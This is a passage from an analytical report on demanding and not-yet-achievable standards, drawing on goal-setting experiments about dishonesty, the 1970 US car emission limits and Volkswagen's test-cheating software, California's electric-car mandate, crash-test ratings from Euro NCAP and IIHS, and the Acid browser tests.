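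The researchers assigned the goals, so they could not study who would choose one. Sitkin and co-authors argued in 2011 that stretch goals do most harm to organisations that are performing badly and have little spare money, staff or time. They argued that these organisations are also the most likely to adopt such goals, because they are desperate for a turnaround. This argument is theoretical, and the simulation did not test it. The argument applies better to voluntary promises than to laws, which bind strong and weak firms alike. It also fits the view of Holden Karnofsky, of Anthropic, that goals should be ambitious but achievable, as long as "achievable" means achievable by the organisation making the promise, not by the best one in the industry.

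### Claiming to have reached the goal

People who miss a goal can also falsely claim that they met it. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had 154 undergraduates make words from seven letters in seven one-minute rounds. One group was told to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, which about a tenth of pilot participants could reach. A third had the same goal and was offered $2 for each round in which they reached it.

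The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box to say whether they had made nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their words and their claims in separate sealed boxes. Unknown to the students, the researchers could match the two because each person had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round.

| Instructions | Reached nine words (average per round) | Claimed to | Overstated at least once | Overstated after making eight words |
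|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 12% | 14% | 11% | 15% |
| Goal of nine | 13% | 18% | 23% | 34% |
| Goal of nine, with pay | 24% | 33% | 30% | 48% |

In the paid group, at least a quarter of the claims of success were false. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since careless people would also understate their results, and people in the groups with goals clearly overstated theirs more often than they understated them. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not statistically significant, so the goal alone may have been enough to tempt people. The goals also had no significant effect on how many valid words people made, perhaps because persistence can't help much in one minute.

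Most participants were honest, however. The paid students took their own earnings out of an envelope, and only one took any money (a single dollar) for a round they had admitted missing. People mainly lied when they had come close to the goal. Those who overstated their results in some rounds and admitted missing the goal in others averaged 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that people find a small lie easier to justify and a near miss harder to admit.

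This implies that false claims of meeting a standard are least likely while every product is far from passing, and become more likely as products improve. Outside checks therefore matter most when an industry seems close to meeting the standard. False claims would also make the economic models harder to test. Costrell and Kleit both predict that few firms will narrowly miss a standard, but near misses would also be rare in the records if the firms that narrowly missed reported that they had passed.

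Schweitzer and colleagues caution that their participants were anonymous, and that goals may not increase dishonesty where others can see the results. But large companies have also misbehaved under demanding targets. Some carmakers cheated on emission tests. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears set difficult goals for the advisers in its car repair shops. Californian investigators found that the shops made unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time, and the company's chairman admitted that its goal-setting had contributed to this.

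Researchers disagree about how much weight to give such cases. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that managers prescribe goals too freely and overlook the side effects. Locke and Latham objected, and Ordóñez and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that goals are like a strong medicine, which can help but needs careful dosing and monitoring. Both sides accept that goals can improve performance. The experiments show that goals can also cause dishonesty, but they can't show how often this happens in companies.

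It may help to set a learning goal, which is to find methods that work, instead of an outcome goal, which is to reach a particular result. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, found that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, and that outcome goals had worse ethical effects when they were harder. In a business game that Strategic Management Insight describes, players with learning goals won nearly twice the market share of players with outcome goals or no goals. A safety standard can include learning goals as well, such as the draft SL5 standard's instruction that companies fund research on detecting hidden attacks in training data.

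Standards that tighten on a schedule also risk encouraging unethical behavior. In the experiment reported in *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, people behaved less ethically when they faced one high goal after another.

### Differences between participants and companies

The biggest difference is that a laboratory participant's ability hardly changes during a short task, such as making words for a minute, so performance levels off. Lawmakers who adopt a technology-forcing standard expect firms to become more capable through years of research, so a plateau in the laboratory is weak evidence that firms would reach one. The airline simulation is more relevant because its players could discover better strategies, but at least a few people had already shown that its stretch goal was possible.

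Participants also could not change the goal. They could pursue it, aim lower or lie, whereas a company can lobby for a delay, challenge the rule in court or rewrite its own promise. That makes abandoning the goal more attractive to companies than it was to students.

Each player in the simulation ran a separate airline and never learned how the others were doing. Real companies, however, watch their competitors closely. If a rival met a safety standard, they would know it was achievable and might recommit to it. But if they saw a rival ignore the standard and prosper, their commitment would probably weaken faster than it did after any shortfall in the experiments.

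Finally, people within a company can differ in their commitment to a safety target. The executive who announces it may still believe in it after the engineers have stopped, or the engineers may keep working on it after the executive has moved the money elsewhere. The results of a questionnaire like the one the students filled in would therefore depend on who in the company answered it.

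## Car laws written before the technology existed

After Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, American carmakers lobbied to change the limits, challenged them in court and watched how their rivals responded.

Earlier regulators had waited for technology to be available before requiring it. The National Research Council recounts that when a Los Angeles official wanted to require emission controls in the 1950s, the county's lawyers advised that any rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on sale. This gave carmakers little reason to sell one. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls, according to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a later D.C. Circuit appeals-court decision on the new law's deadline. The companies settled and agreed to stop filing joint statements with the agencies that set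 emission limits, according to MIT OpenCourseWare.

### The limits and the deadline

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the 90 per cent cuts into limits per mile driven. The limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide for 1975 models, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides for 1976 models. Each car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

General Motors' president wrote to Senator Muskie that the goals were not "technologically possible within the time frame required", in a letter quoted in Moore's *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, was among those who warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

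Politics may have shaped the date more than engineering did. The Nixon administration had proposed the same limits for 1980, and the Senate committee brought them forward by five years. Downing and Brady (1978), in *Implementing the Clean Air Act*, report one observer's explanation that the committee's staff wanted Muskie to look tougher on pollution than the president. The observer worked for the American Petroleum Institute, an oil-industry lobby, so his account warrants some caution.

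Congress let EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the carmakers had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology was not available, a National Academy of Sciences study did not contradict that conclusion, and a delay was essential to the public interest.

### Five hundred test cars

Five manufacturers asked for the extra year in the spring of 1972. EPA collected results from 500 test cars, 116 of them run by companies that made catalysts and similar equipment. Only one car had met both limits, and none had stayed within them for the full 50,000 miles. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, still refused the delay because he calculated that the manufacturers could probably comply in time.

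His staff started from a car's emissions after 4,000 miles, when the engine had settled down, and estimated how they would change with age:

50,000-mile emissions = 4,000-mile emissions × deterioration factor

One Chrysler test car emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at the start. To account for aging, EPA multiplied this by a factor of 0.67 and got 0.18 grams, well under the limit of 0.41. But a factor below 1 means the car gets cleaner as it ages. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5, which would have put the same car at 0.68 grams, so it would have failed.

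EPA had even less data for General Motors, which had mostly tested a different type of catalyst. The agency took the emissions of a GM engine with no catalyst and assumed that a catalyst tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on it. EPA therefore based its forecast for the whole industry on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical GM car.

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus. The judges accepted that he could rely on technology still in development, but they wanted better reasons for believing the forecast. They also thought that wrongly refusing a one-year delay was riskier than wrongly granting one. A refusal could eliminate a great many jobs, while a delay would do little harm to the air, since 1974 models already emitted 80 per cent less hydrocarbons than uncontrolled cars.

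The judges did not believe EPA would use the law's main threat, its power to stop the sale of every car that failed. About one American job in seven depended on the car industry, and they wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Kleit's model of enforcement is based on the same doubt. In it, firms do no early research because they expect relief.

An EPA official had argued that refusing the delay was safer, because the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court's reply considered competition between the regulated firms, which Kleit's model leaves out. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If GM could not comply in 1974, the government would probably lower the standard to whatever GM could manage, after Ford had paid to equip its factories for the strict one. Emission controls at that time also made cars accelerate more slowly and stall more often, so Ford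 would be selling a worse car than GM. A firm that foresees this has a good reason to avoid complying first.

The court thought that a short delay, granted early, would make the 1976 deadline more credible. That prediction was wrong, because further delays followed. But the court's point about the leader still holds, and it applies to any standard that a regulator might relax at the last minute.

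### California goes first

The technology had improved by the time Ruckelshaus decided again in April 1973. His new decision appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Six cars from GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the 1975 limits at the end and two came close. Ruckelshaus judged that models making up 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly pass.

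Most of these cars relied on a catalytic converter, a metal container in the exhaust pipe holding a catalyst, usually a thin coating of platinum or similar metals. The catalyst helps burn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust before they leave the car. Some other designs, including diesel engines and a new type of petrol engine, could also meet the limits, but no one could build enough of them by 1975.

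The remaining doubt was about mass production. The industry would need about ten million converters in the first year, and nobody had mass-produced them for cars. GM and Ford warned that production lines might stop. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted this, since both companies wanted a delay, but two suppliers also warned of problems. Walker Manufacturing, which made converter parts, gave the stronger warning, and the chemical company W. R. Grace gave a milder one. The other four suppliers were more confident about their own output, but none denied that the overall process could run into trouble. Ruckelshaus gave the suppliers' evidence extra weight because they stood to lose money from a delay.

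Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension but set interim limits. For most of the country, they were 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, which he thought most models could meet without a converter. For California, they were 0.9 and 9 grams, which he expected to require a converter on every passenger car.

California was a convenient place to introduce converters first. It had controlled car emissions before the federal government did, and the Clean Air Act let it set stricter limits than the rest of the country if EPA granted a waiver. Californians bought about a tenth of the nation's new cars, enough for manufacturers to learn how to build converters in quantity without risking their whole output. Ford and GM had themselves proposed starting there.

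The converters also needed a different fuel, because oil companies added lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and lead ruins a catalyst. Carmakers could not make thousands of petrol stations install another pump, so the government regulated the fuel industry too. EPA required petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon to be generally available by July 1974. The oil company Texaco said it could not get below 0.07 grams by the time the fuel reached service stations. Schmalensee and Stavins (2019), in *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*, date the phasing down of lead in American petrol from these rules.

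In the 1975 model year, 81 per cent of new American cars had a catalytic converter, far more than the Californian limits alone required. One likely reason is that earlier controls adjusted the engine in ways that hurt performance and fuel economy, and converters let engineers undo some of those adjustments. Once a carmaker had paid to develop converters, it had commercial reasons to fit them to cars sold outside California.

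### Late, and weaker on one pollutant

Congress and EPA postponed the final limits several more times. In 1974, Congress delayed them to protect fuel supplies during the oil crisis. In 1975, EPA granted another year because it feared that converters might produce a sulphuric acid mist. *Engineering the Environment* (Lee, 2013) describes a debate within the agency about its responsibility for such side effects. The 1977 amendments to the Act set new dates and raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams.

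| Pollutant | Uncontrolled car | Limit in the 1970 law | Interim limit, 1975 | Limit finally applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 by 1975 | 1.5 | 0.41 in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 by 1975 | 15 | 3.4 in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 by 1976 | 3.1 | 1.0 in 1981 |

(All figures are in grams per mile, and the years are model years.)

The first converters did little about nitrogen oxides. Carmakers met the 1981 limits with the three-way catalyst, which reduces all three pollutants at once but works well only if the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of petrol by weight. A carburettor could not hold that ratio steadily enough, so engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer that adjusted the fuel many times a minute. In 1981, 69 per cent of new cars had a three-way catalyst or fuel injection.

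The original nitrogen oxide figure eventually became law. Amendments passed in 1990 required another 60 per cent cut, from 1.0 to 0.4 grams, by 1994, eighteen years after the first deadline.

The 1975 deadline probably cut emissions sooner, even though carmakers didn't meet the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits until about 1980, the date the Nixon administration had first proposed. The 1975 interim limits were 63 per cent below the 1970 level for hydrocarbons and 56 per cent below for carbon monoxide. With a 1980 deadline, carmakers would have had little reason to put converters in four-fifths of their cars by 1975.

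New cars were cleaner, but Downing and Brady point out that most American cities still violated federal air-quality standards in the summer of 1977, after the Act's final deadline for meeting them. The car limits applied only to new vehicles, and drivers keep old ones for years.

### Who believed the threat

Downing and Brady found it strange that carmakers took the law seriously at all, since "brinkmanship only works if the threats made are credible". GM and Ford, which invested heavily in research and equipment, seem to have taken it more seriously than Chrysler. *Regulator credibility* cites Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) for the explanation that Chrysler may have held back because it expected regulators not to enforce the law. Congress had given EPA few options besides a short suspension and a shutdown that nobody expected, so a company could reasonably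 conclude that the agency would have to back down.

This fits Kleit's model, but Chrysler's conduct has other possible explanations. It was the smallest of the three companies and had less money to spend. It also preferred to clean up the engine itself, and in 1975 it sold a "lean-burn" engine as an alternative to the converter. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) lists in its timeline a 1969 paper by Chrysler's head of emission control, titled "We've done the job—What's next?" A company that sincerely thought the problem was nearly solved would also have spent less on converters.

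Even if GM and Ford doubted the threat, each had a reason to invest because the other might succeed. If Ford had a working converter and GM did not, the government could enforce the limits without shutting down the industry, and GM would lose sales to Ford. The hearings increased this pressure by showing each company how far the others had got. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how EPA's technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 produced information for carmakers, suppliers and consumer groups as well as the agency.

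*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the emission limits with a 1969 plan by the US Department of Transportation to require airbags, and attributes their different results largely to how regulators implemented each policy. Both policies applied to the same companies at about the same time. Carmakers began fitting catalysts within five years, while the airbag requirement went through court challenges, delays and a cancellation, and most new cars had no airbags until the 1990s. This is one of the better comparisons available, but the cases differ in other ways. Congress wrote the emission limits into law, whereas department officials could revise the airbag rule themselves, and many drivers disliked the idea of an explosive device in the steering wheel.

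In *Forcing technological change*, Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) found that component suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that carmakers gradually took over the lead. They drew on patents, expert interviews, engineering papers and learning curves, which track how costs fall with experience. In 1972 EPA had complained that carmakers slowed progress by not working closely with their suppliers. A rule that made converters valuable gave outside firms a reason to work on a problem that carmakers had neglected.

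The 1970 limits required new products but no scientific breakthrough. According to *Radical Technology-Forcing*, firms met nearly all of that era's first round of pollution standards by adding existing technology to the end of the pipe. Chemists already knew how to clean exhaust with a catalyst, but the converter was a new type of component for carmakers, who adopted it only after years of trying to get by with changes to the engine.

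### What the patents show

Patents offer a way to check whether the law led to new inventions or only to the use of old ones. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) identifies 2,098 successful US patent applications by firms for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. The researchers searched patent records by keyword and category, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, stayed below fifty a year for most of the 1980s and rose again around 1990.

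They then tested whether firms applied for more patents when regulation was stricter, measuring strictness by the estimated amount that required equipment added to the cost of a car. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for the total number of car patents, in case firms were inventing more overall. Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the years around the two major laws. The link was stronger in the first period and held for both carmakers and suppliers.

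American firms also responded more strongly than foreign ones, but only in the early 1970s. This partly supports the business scholar Michael Porter's idea that strict rules at home can make a country's firms more competitive, but it doesn't show that the firms gained financially. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had taken the money from other research.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention, because patents vary greatly in value and firms don't patent everything they invent. Lee and colleagues also assumed that equipment costs stayed the same from 1970 to 1972, so their measure of strictness barely changed in the years when they found the strongest effect. The timing of the surge is good evidence that the law mattered, but the statistical model adds less support than the size of the database might suggest.

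There is also some doubt about whether technology-forcing caused the second surge in patents. Lee and colleagues treat the 1990 amendments as another technology-forcing law, but Moore, a former lawyer for the Senate committee responsible for the Act, argues that Congress abandoned technology-forcing in 1990. He says the first stage of the new limits mostly copied California's existing requirements. If he is right, the later patents were a response to a strict standard that carmakers already knew how to meet, or to California's own tougher rules.

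The fall in patents after the mid-1970s also has two plausible explanations. Firms may have relaxed once Congress kept postponing the deadline, as Kleit's model predicts. Or they may have finished most of the inventing. Lee and colleagues think the industry possibly had a three-way catalyst by then and was still working to make it reliable.

Engineers kept developing the technology once it existed. Johnson argues that carmakers would probably not have tackled emissions without regulation, but that in the 1980s engineers came to see efficient combustion as an interesting problem in its own right. The sensors and computers they installed to control exhaust began the computerisation of cars, which nobody had planned in 1970.

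### California's electric cars

In 1990 California tried the same approach with a harder target. Its Air Resources Board required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 per cent of the largest carmakers' sales in the state by 1998, 5 per cent by 2001 and 10 per cent by 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars, and the batteries of the time were heavy and expensive and ran down quickly.

The board weakened the rule repeatedly. In 1996 it dropped the targets for 1998 to 2002. It later let carmakers earn part of their credit from very clean petrol cars and hybrids. In 2002 carmakers won a court order blocking the rule, and the board then rewrote the requirements again. Battery cars passed 10 per cent of new-car sales in California only in the early 2020s, nearly twenty years after the original deadline.

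The rule still had some effect. Carmakers built several thousand electric cars in the 1990s, including GM's EV1, and gained experience with motors and control systems. Lee and colleagues cite zero-emission vehicles as another case in which regulation pushed carmakers toward a technology that made much of their existing expertise obsolete. The credits probably mattered more in the long run. A company that sold more electric cars than required could sell its spare credits to one that sold too few. While established firms were resisting electric cars, these credit sales gave Tesla, a newcomer, an important source of income when it was still losing money.

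However, the electric car owes more to the lithium-ion battery, which electronics companies developed for cameras, phones and laptops, than to California's rule. Without that battery, the board would probably have kept postponing its targets. The catalytic converter was close to ready when Congress acted, but the battery took another two decades to become cheap enough for electric cars, and the rule could do little to speed that up.

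California's current version, from 2022, requires all new cars sold in the state to be zero-emission vehicles or plug-in hybrids by 2035. EPA granted the necessary waiver in December 2024. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress cancelling the waiver. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress could not revoke a waiver this way. While the resolution stands, California cannot enforce the 2035 rule.

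### Volkswagen's software

The limit on nitrogen oxides kept falling, and by the mid-2000s the federal standard was 0.07 grams per mile, a fiftieth of what a car without emission controls emitted. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in America as clean and economical. When its engineers could not meet the limit with a design they thought customers would buy, they wrote software that recognised the official test, ran the emission controls fully during it, and turned them down on the road.

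Volkswagen sold more than half a million such cars in the United States before EPA exposed the scheme in 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University found the first strong evidence by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit. A BMW diesel in the same study mostly complied, so the standard was achievable, though meeting it cost more than Volkswagen wanted to pay.

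In the word-puzzle experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, students lied mostly when they had narrowly missed their goal, whereas Volkswagen missed its goal by a very wide margin. The students may have been uncomfortable telling a big lie, but an engineering team that has found a reliable way to pass a test doesn't have to report a false number, because the test produces it.

The weakness was in how regulators measured emissions. As the National Research Council described in 2006, manufacturers tested prototypes and submitted the results, and regulators later checked some cars that customers had been driving. The later check was a sensible precaution against cars that wore out early, but it used a fixed laboratory procedure that software could recognise. A less predictable test caught the cheating, which testing more cars in the same way would have missed.

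### Brakes that work without the driver

The most recent dispute concerns automatic emergency braking, in which a car detects a likely collision and brakes by itself. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to make a basic version standard by 2022, and they largely did. In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, issued a much stricter rule, FMVSS 127. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour without the driver's help, and to detect pedestrians in the dark.

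The carmakers' trade association called this practically impossible with available technology and said only one car had met the stopping requirements in NHTSA's own tests. That car was a Toyota Corolla, an inexpensive, mass-market model. NHTSA took the same result as evidence that the rule was feasible. The stopping requirements were not strictly an unmet standard, since one car could already meet them. But one test-track result doesn't prove that a system will avoid braking for no reason in years of daily traffic, which was among the industry's concerns.

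NHTSA's draft would have given carmakers three years to meet most of the requirements and four to meet the rest, but the agency conceded more time in the final rule, which set a deadline of September 2029. It then rejected most of the association's requests to soften the requirements themselves, and the association challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit in January 2025. Because the published deadline is still years away, the case so far is better evidence of how an industry responds to a demanding rule than of whether it will comply.

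### Dates and direction

In three of these disputes, regulators delayed their deadlines more than they weakened their aims. Carmakers got five or six more years to meet the 1970 limits, two decades for electric cars and an extra year or two for automatic brakes. Regulators also relaxed some requirements. The nitrogen oxide limit was two and a half times the original for thirteen years, and California accepted hybrids where it had once required battery-electric cars. But no regulator announced that the original aim had been a mistake, so suppliers could expect a market eventually and had a reason to keep working. By contrast, the cancellation of California's waiver in 2025 threatened the aim itself.

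How a regulator postpones a deadline also affects who gains. In 1973 EPA announced its postponement more than a year before the 1975 models went on sale and still required converters in California, so a company that had invested in converters could use them. A late and complete reprieve would have rewarded the companies that had done the least. *Technology Forcing* (1990) warns that when rules are too strict, firms "can count upon somebody stepping in" to relieve them. Partial relief lowers that risk because a firm that has done nothing still faces some requirements.

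All the rules set a number that outsiders could measure, and for emissions that number closely tracked the harm. A gram of carbon monoxide is equally harmful whichever car it comes from, so partial compliance still helped. Volkswagen could exploit the test only until someone measured its cars' emissions on the road. This success would be harder to repeat where partial compliance adds little safety or where nobody can measure the result outside the test.

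The Clean Air Act is famous partly because it worked, so it may give too favorable a picture of such laws. The airbag plan and the early electric-car targets involved many of the same companies and the same kind of legal force, but both took more than twenty years to produce the intended results.

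## Public tests that most products failed at first

A carmaker can keep selling a car that does badly in a voluntary crash test, and loses only the customers who hear about the result and care. These tests have still changed how companies build cars, sometimes within a few years. Most of them were not strictly unmet standards, because a few cars usually did well from the start, but carmakers' early objections were much the same as if no car had passed.

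### The fourth star

In the mid-1990s European law required only one full-scale crash test, in which a car hit a solid block head-on and inspectors measured how far the steering column moved. Government researchers had developed more realistic tests of front and side impacts, but carmakers did not yet have to pass them. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which public road agencies founded with motoring and consumer groups, adopted these tests and published the results. Each car received two ratings of up to four stars, one for protecting the people inside and one for protecting pedestrians.

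The first Euro NCAP results, in February 1997, covered seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta did best with three stars, while the Rover 100 earned one and went off sale a few months later. Carmakers replied that they would have to build cars "like battering rams" to pass and that nobody could produce a four-star car (The AA, *20 years of Euro NCAP*, 2017). Five months later, only one of 13 family cars, the Volvo S40, earned four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997).

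Volvo Cars says it began producing the S40 in 1995, before Euro NCAP existed. When carmakers first objected that no car could earn four stars, they were therefore probably wrong, because Volvo was already selling one that could. Some standards seem unmet only because nobody has tested existing products against them.

Other companies then tried to catch up. According to the car magazine Evo, Renault was disappointed by its Laguna's three stars and made safety a priority. Its next Mégane earned four. Euro NCAP had meanwhile added an optional test, in which the car slides sideways into a pole, to show the value of head airbags. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) reports that this made a fifth star possible and that a new Laguna became the first car to earn it, in June 2001. Critics then suggested that five stars were too much to ask of a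 very small car, but the Renault Modus earned five in November 2004, according to the European Commission.

Some Renault dealers also applied the Modus's five-star rating to a version that Euro NCAP had not tested. This was the cheapest version, the Authentique, which lacked the tested car's curtain airbags. When reporters for The Independent's *NCAP stars lose their sparkle* spoke to seven dealers, six described the Authentique as a five-star car. Renault replied that this version made up only 1.2 per cent of Modus sales.

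### Few stars for protecting pedestrians

Euro NCAP published pedestrian scores for the same cars, and carmakers mostly ignored them. Even the four-star S40 failed every test of how its bumper and bonnet edge would strike a person's legs. Euro NCAP revised the pedestrian tests in 2002 to encourage improvement, with modest results. In 2005, the Citroën C6 became the first car to earn four pedestrian stars, using a bonnet that popped up when sensors detected a collision with a person. Few other carmakers copied it. Carsales' *Euro NCAP retains five-star scoring* (2008) reported that four of the five cars in Euro NCAP's August 2008 batch earned five stars for protecting occupants, but none earned more than two for pedestrians.

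The most likely reason is that a buyer who pays extra for a stronger cabin is protected by it, while a softer bonnet mostly protects pedestrians. Pedestrian protection may also have been harder to fit, but publicity alone seems to have been a weak incentive when the people at risk weren't the customers.

In 2009 Euro NCAP combined its separate ratings into one. To earn five stars, a car now needed a good total and an adequate score in every area, so a company could no longer advertise top marks while neglecting pedestrian safety. Pop-up bonnets and similar features became more common afterwards. But the European Union also adopted a new pedestrian-safety regulation that year, so it is hard to say how much of the change the rating caused.

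Euro NCAP's second reason for the overhaul was that by 2007 so many cars had five stars for occupant protection that the rating barely distinguished between them, and newspapers were losing interest. Since then it has typically revised its tests every two years. Carmakers can still choose to do badly, as Ford did in 2017, when its Mustang earned two stars.

### The small overlap test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, began rating cars in 1995. In its first test, 40 per cent of the car's width hit a barrier. According to Collision Repair Magazine, fewer than 20 per cent of cars initially earned the top grade, "good", but nearly all did by 2012. People still died in good-rated cars, often when only a front corner hit a tree, a pole or another vehicle.

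IIHS therefore introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier misses most of the structure designed to absorb a crash. In August 2012, IIHS published results for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. It rated two good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor, with the Mercedes C-Class and the Audi A4 among the poor. Volvo Cars' *New crash test aims to drive improvements in frontal collisions* (2012) reprints the announcement, which notes that Volvo had run similar tests since the late 1980s. Its S60 had the strongest structure of the 11. As with Euro NCAP, a company that had worked on the problem before the ratings came out was ahead at first.

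The other carmakers caught up over the next decade. When the programme began, about 10 per cent of the cars IIHS tested were rated good and 40 per cent were rated poor. Two-thirds of 2017 models were rated good. By 2023 virtually every car was, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

When IIHS tested the Honda CR-V in 2012, the barrier pushed more than a foot into the driver's space, and IIHS rated the car marginal. Honda then strengthened the door frame and the side frame under the fender. The 2015 model had 5 inches of intrusion and earned a good rating (IIHS, *Safety gains ground*, 2014).

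The best study of whether these ratings are linked to fewer deaths is *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023), by two researchers connected with IIHS. They compared drivers in police-recorded frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. Drivers of acceptable cars were 11 per cent less likely to die and drivers of marginal cars 5 per cent less likely, though the last difference was not statistically significant.

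The effect in small overlap crashes is probably larger, because the records did not identify these crashes, so the researchers had to include all frontal crashes. But good-rated cars may also have been newer on average and safer in other ways, which would inflate the measured effect. The small difference between good and acceptable cars suggests that most of the benefit came from moving out of the bottom grades.

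### The side nobody tested

IIHS at first ran its small overlap crash test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all rated good for driver protection. For passenger protection, one would have been rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

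The Toyota RAV4 did worst. On the passenger's side, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door came open. When engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also held up much worse on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker metal only where it would help in the test. The other three had similar structures on both sides.

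IIHS was partly responsible for the lopsided SUVs, because it had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more cars quickly. That order was sensible, but some companies had still not strengthened the passenger side four years after the test began.

The institute also ran its older, 40 per cent overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Many countries where people drive on the left run a similar test on the right-hand side of the car, so a company selling the same model worldwide had to make both sides strong. But no other organisation ran the small overlap test.

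IIHS warned in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and did so in October 2017. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported that 10 of the 13 midsize cars in the first group were rated good and none had a marginal or poor structure. Many had new passenger airbags that seemed designed with the test in mind. Part of the improvement may reflect the different type of car, but Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reported that when a later round included small SUVs again, five of seven were rated good. By 2023 nearly all cars were rated good on both sides.

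Carmakers had responded to Euro NCAP's frontal test in a similar way. The dummy's knees always hit the same small areas of the dashboard, so carmakers removed hazards from those areas. Real people's knees hit many other places, some of which still had hard structures behind them. Euro NCAP inspected the whole dashboard and deducted points for hazards the dummy had missed.

The back seat is a larger example. Researchers from IIHS and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia studied crashes from 2007 to 2012, when American rating programmes concentrated on the front seats. In cars from model year 2007 onwards, people wearing seat belts in the back were more likely to die than those in front, after adjusting for age and sex. The front seat had become safer, while the risk in the back was about the same across all the model years in the study.

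Testers can make this kind of selective improvement harder by being less predictable. IIHS tested roof strength on a randomly chosen side, so companies had to reinforce both, and it considered doing the same for the small overlap test, Mays reported for Cars.com.

### Acid2 and Acid3

Web browsers are a clearer case of an unmet standard, because no browser passed either Acid2 or Acid3 when the test was released. Both tests measured compatibility (whether a browser followed the published rules for displaying web pages), not safety. They are useful here because the results were public and anyone could repeat the tests.

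The Web Standards Project, a group that campaigned for browsers to follow common rules, released the Acid2 test in April 2005. A browser passed if it drew a smiling face correctly. Acid3 followed in March 2008 with 100 small tests and a score out of 100.

| Browser | First release to pass Acid2 | First release to score 100 on Acid3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | October 2005 | June 2009 |
| Opera | June 2006 | September 2009 |
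| Firefox | June 2008 | Only after the test became easier in September 2011 |
| Chrome | September 2008 (its first release) | January 2010 |
| Internet Explorer | March 2009 | Only after the test became easier in September 2011 |

Experimental versions passed much sooner. Builds of Opera and of WebKit, the engine inside Safari, both scored 100 on Acid3 within a month of the test's release. Internet Explorer took longest to pass Acid2, but an internal version had passed by December 2007. The Web Standards Project welcomed the news but cautioned that the browser might still have other well-known display faults.

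Some developers complained that their rivals were building for the test. Firefox stayed at 97 on Acid3 because it did not support SVG fonts, a way of describing letter shapes inside a type of image file. Boris Zbarsky, an engineer at Firefox's maker, Mozilla, wrote in a comment reprinted in *Mythbusting* that Opera and WebKit had added "basically just enough to pass Acid3". WebKit's *Scenes from an Acid Test* describes its developers working on these fonts in the final days before reaching 100. That is consistent with Zbarsky's account but doesn't show how useful the result was.

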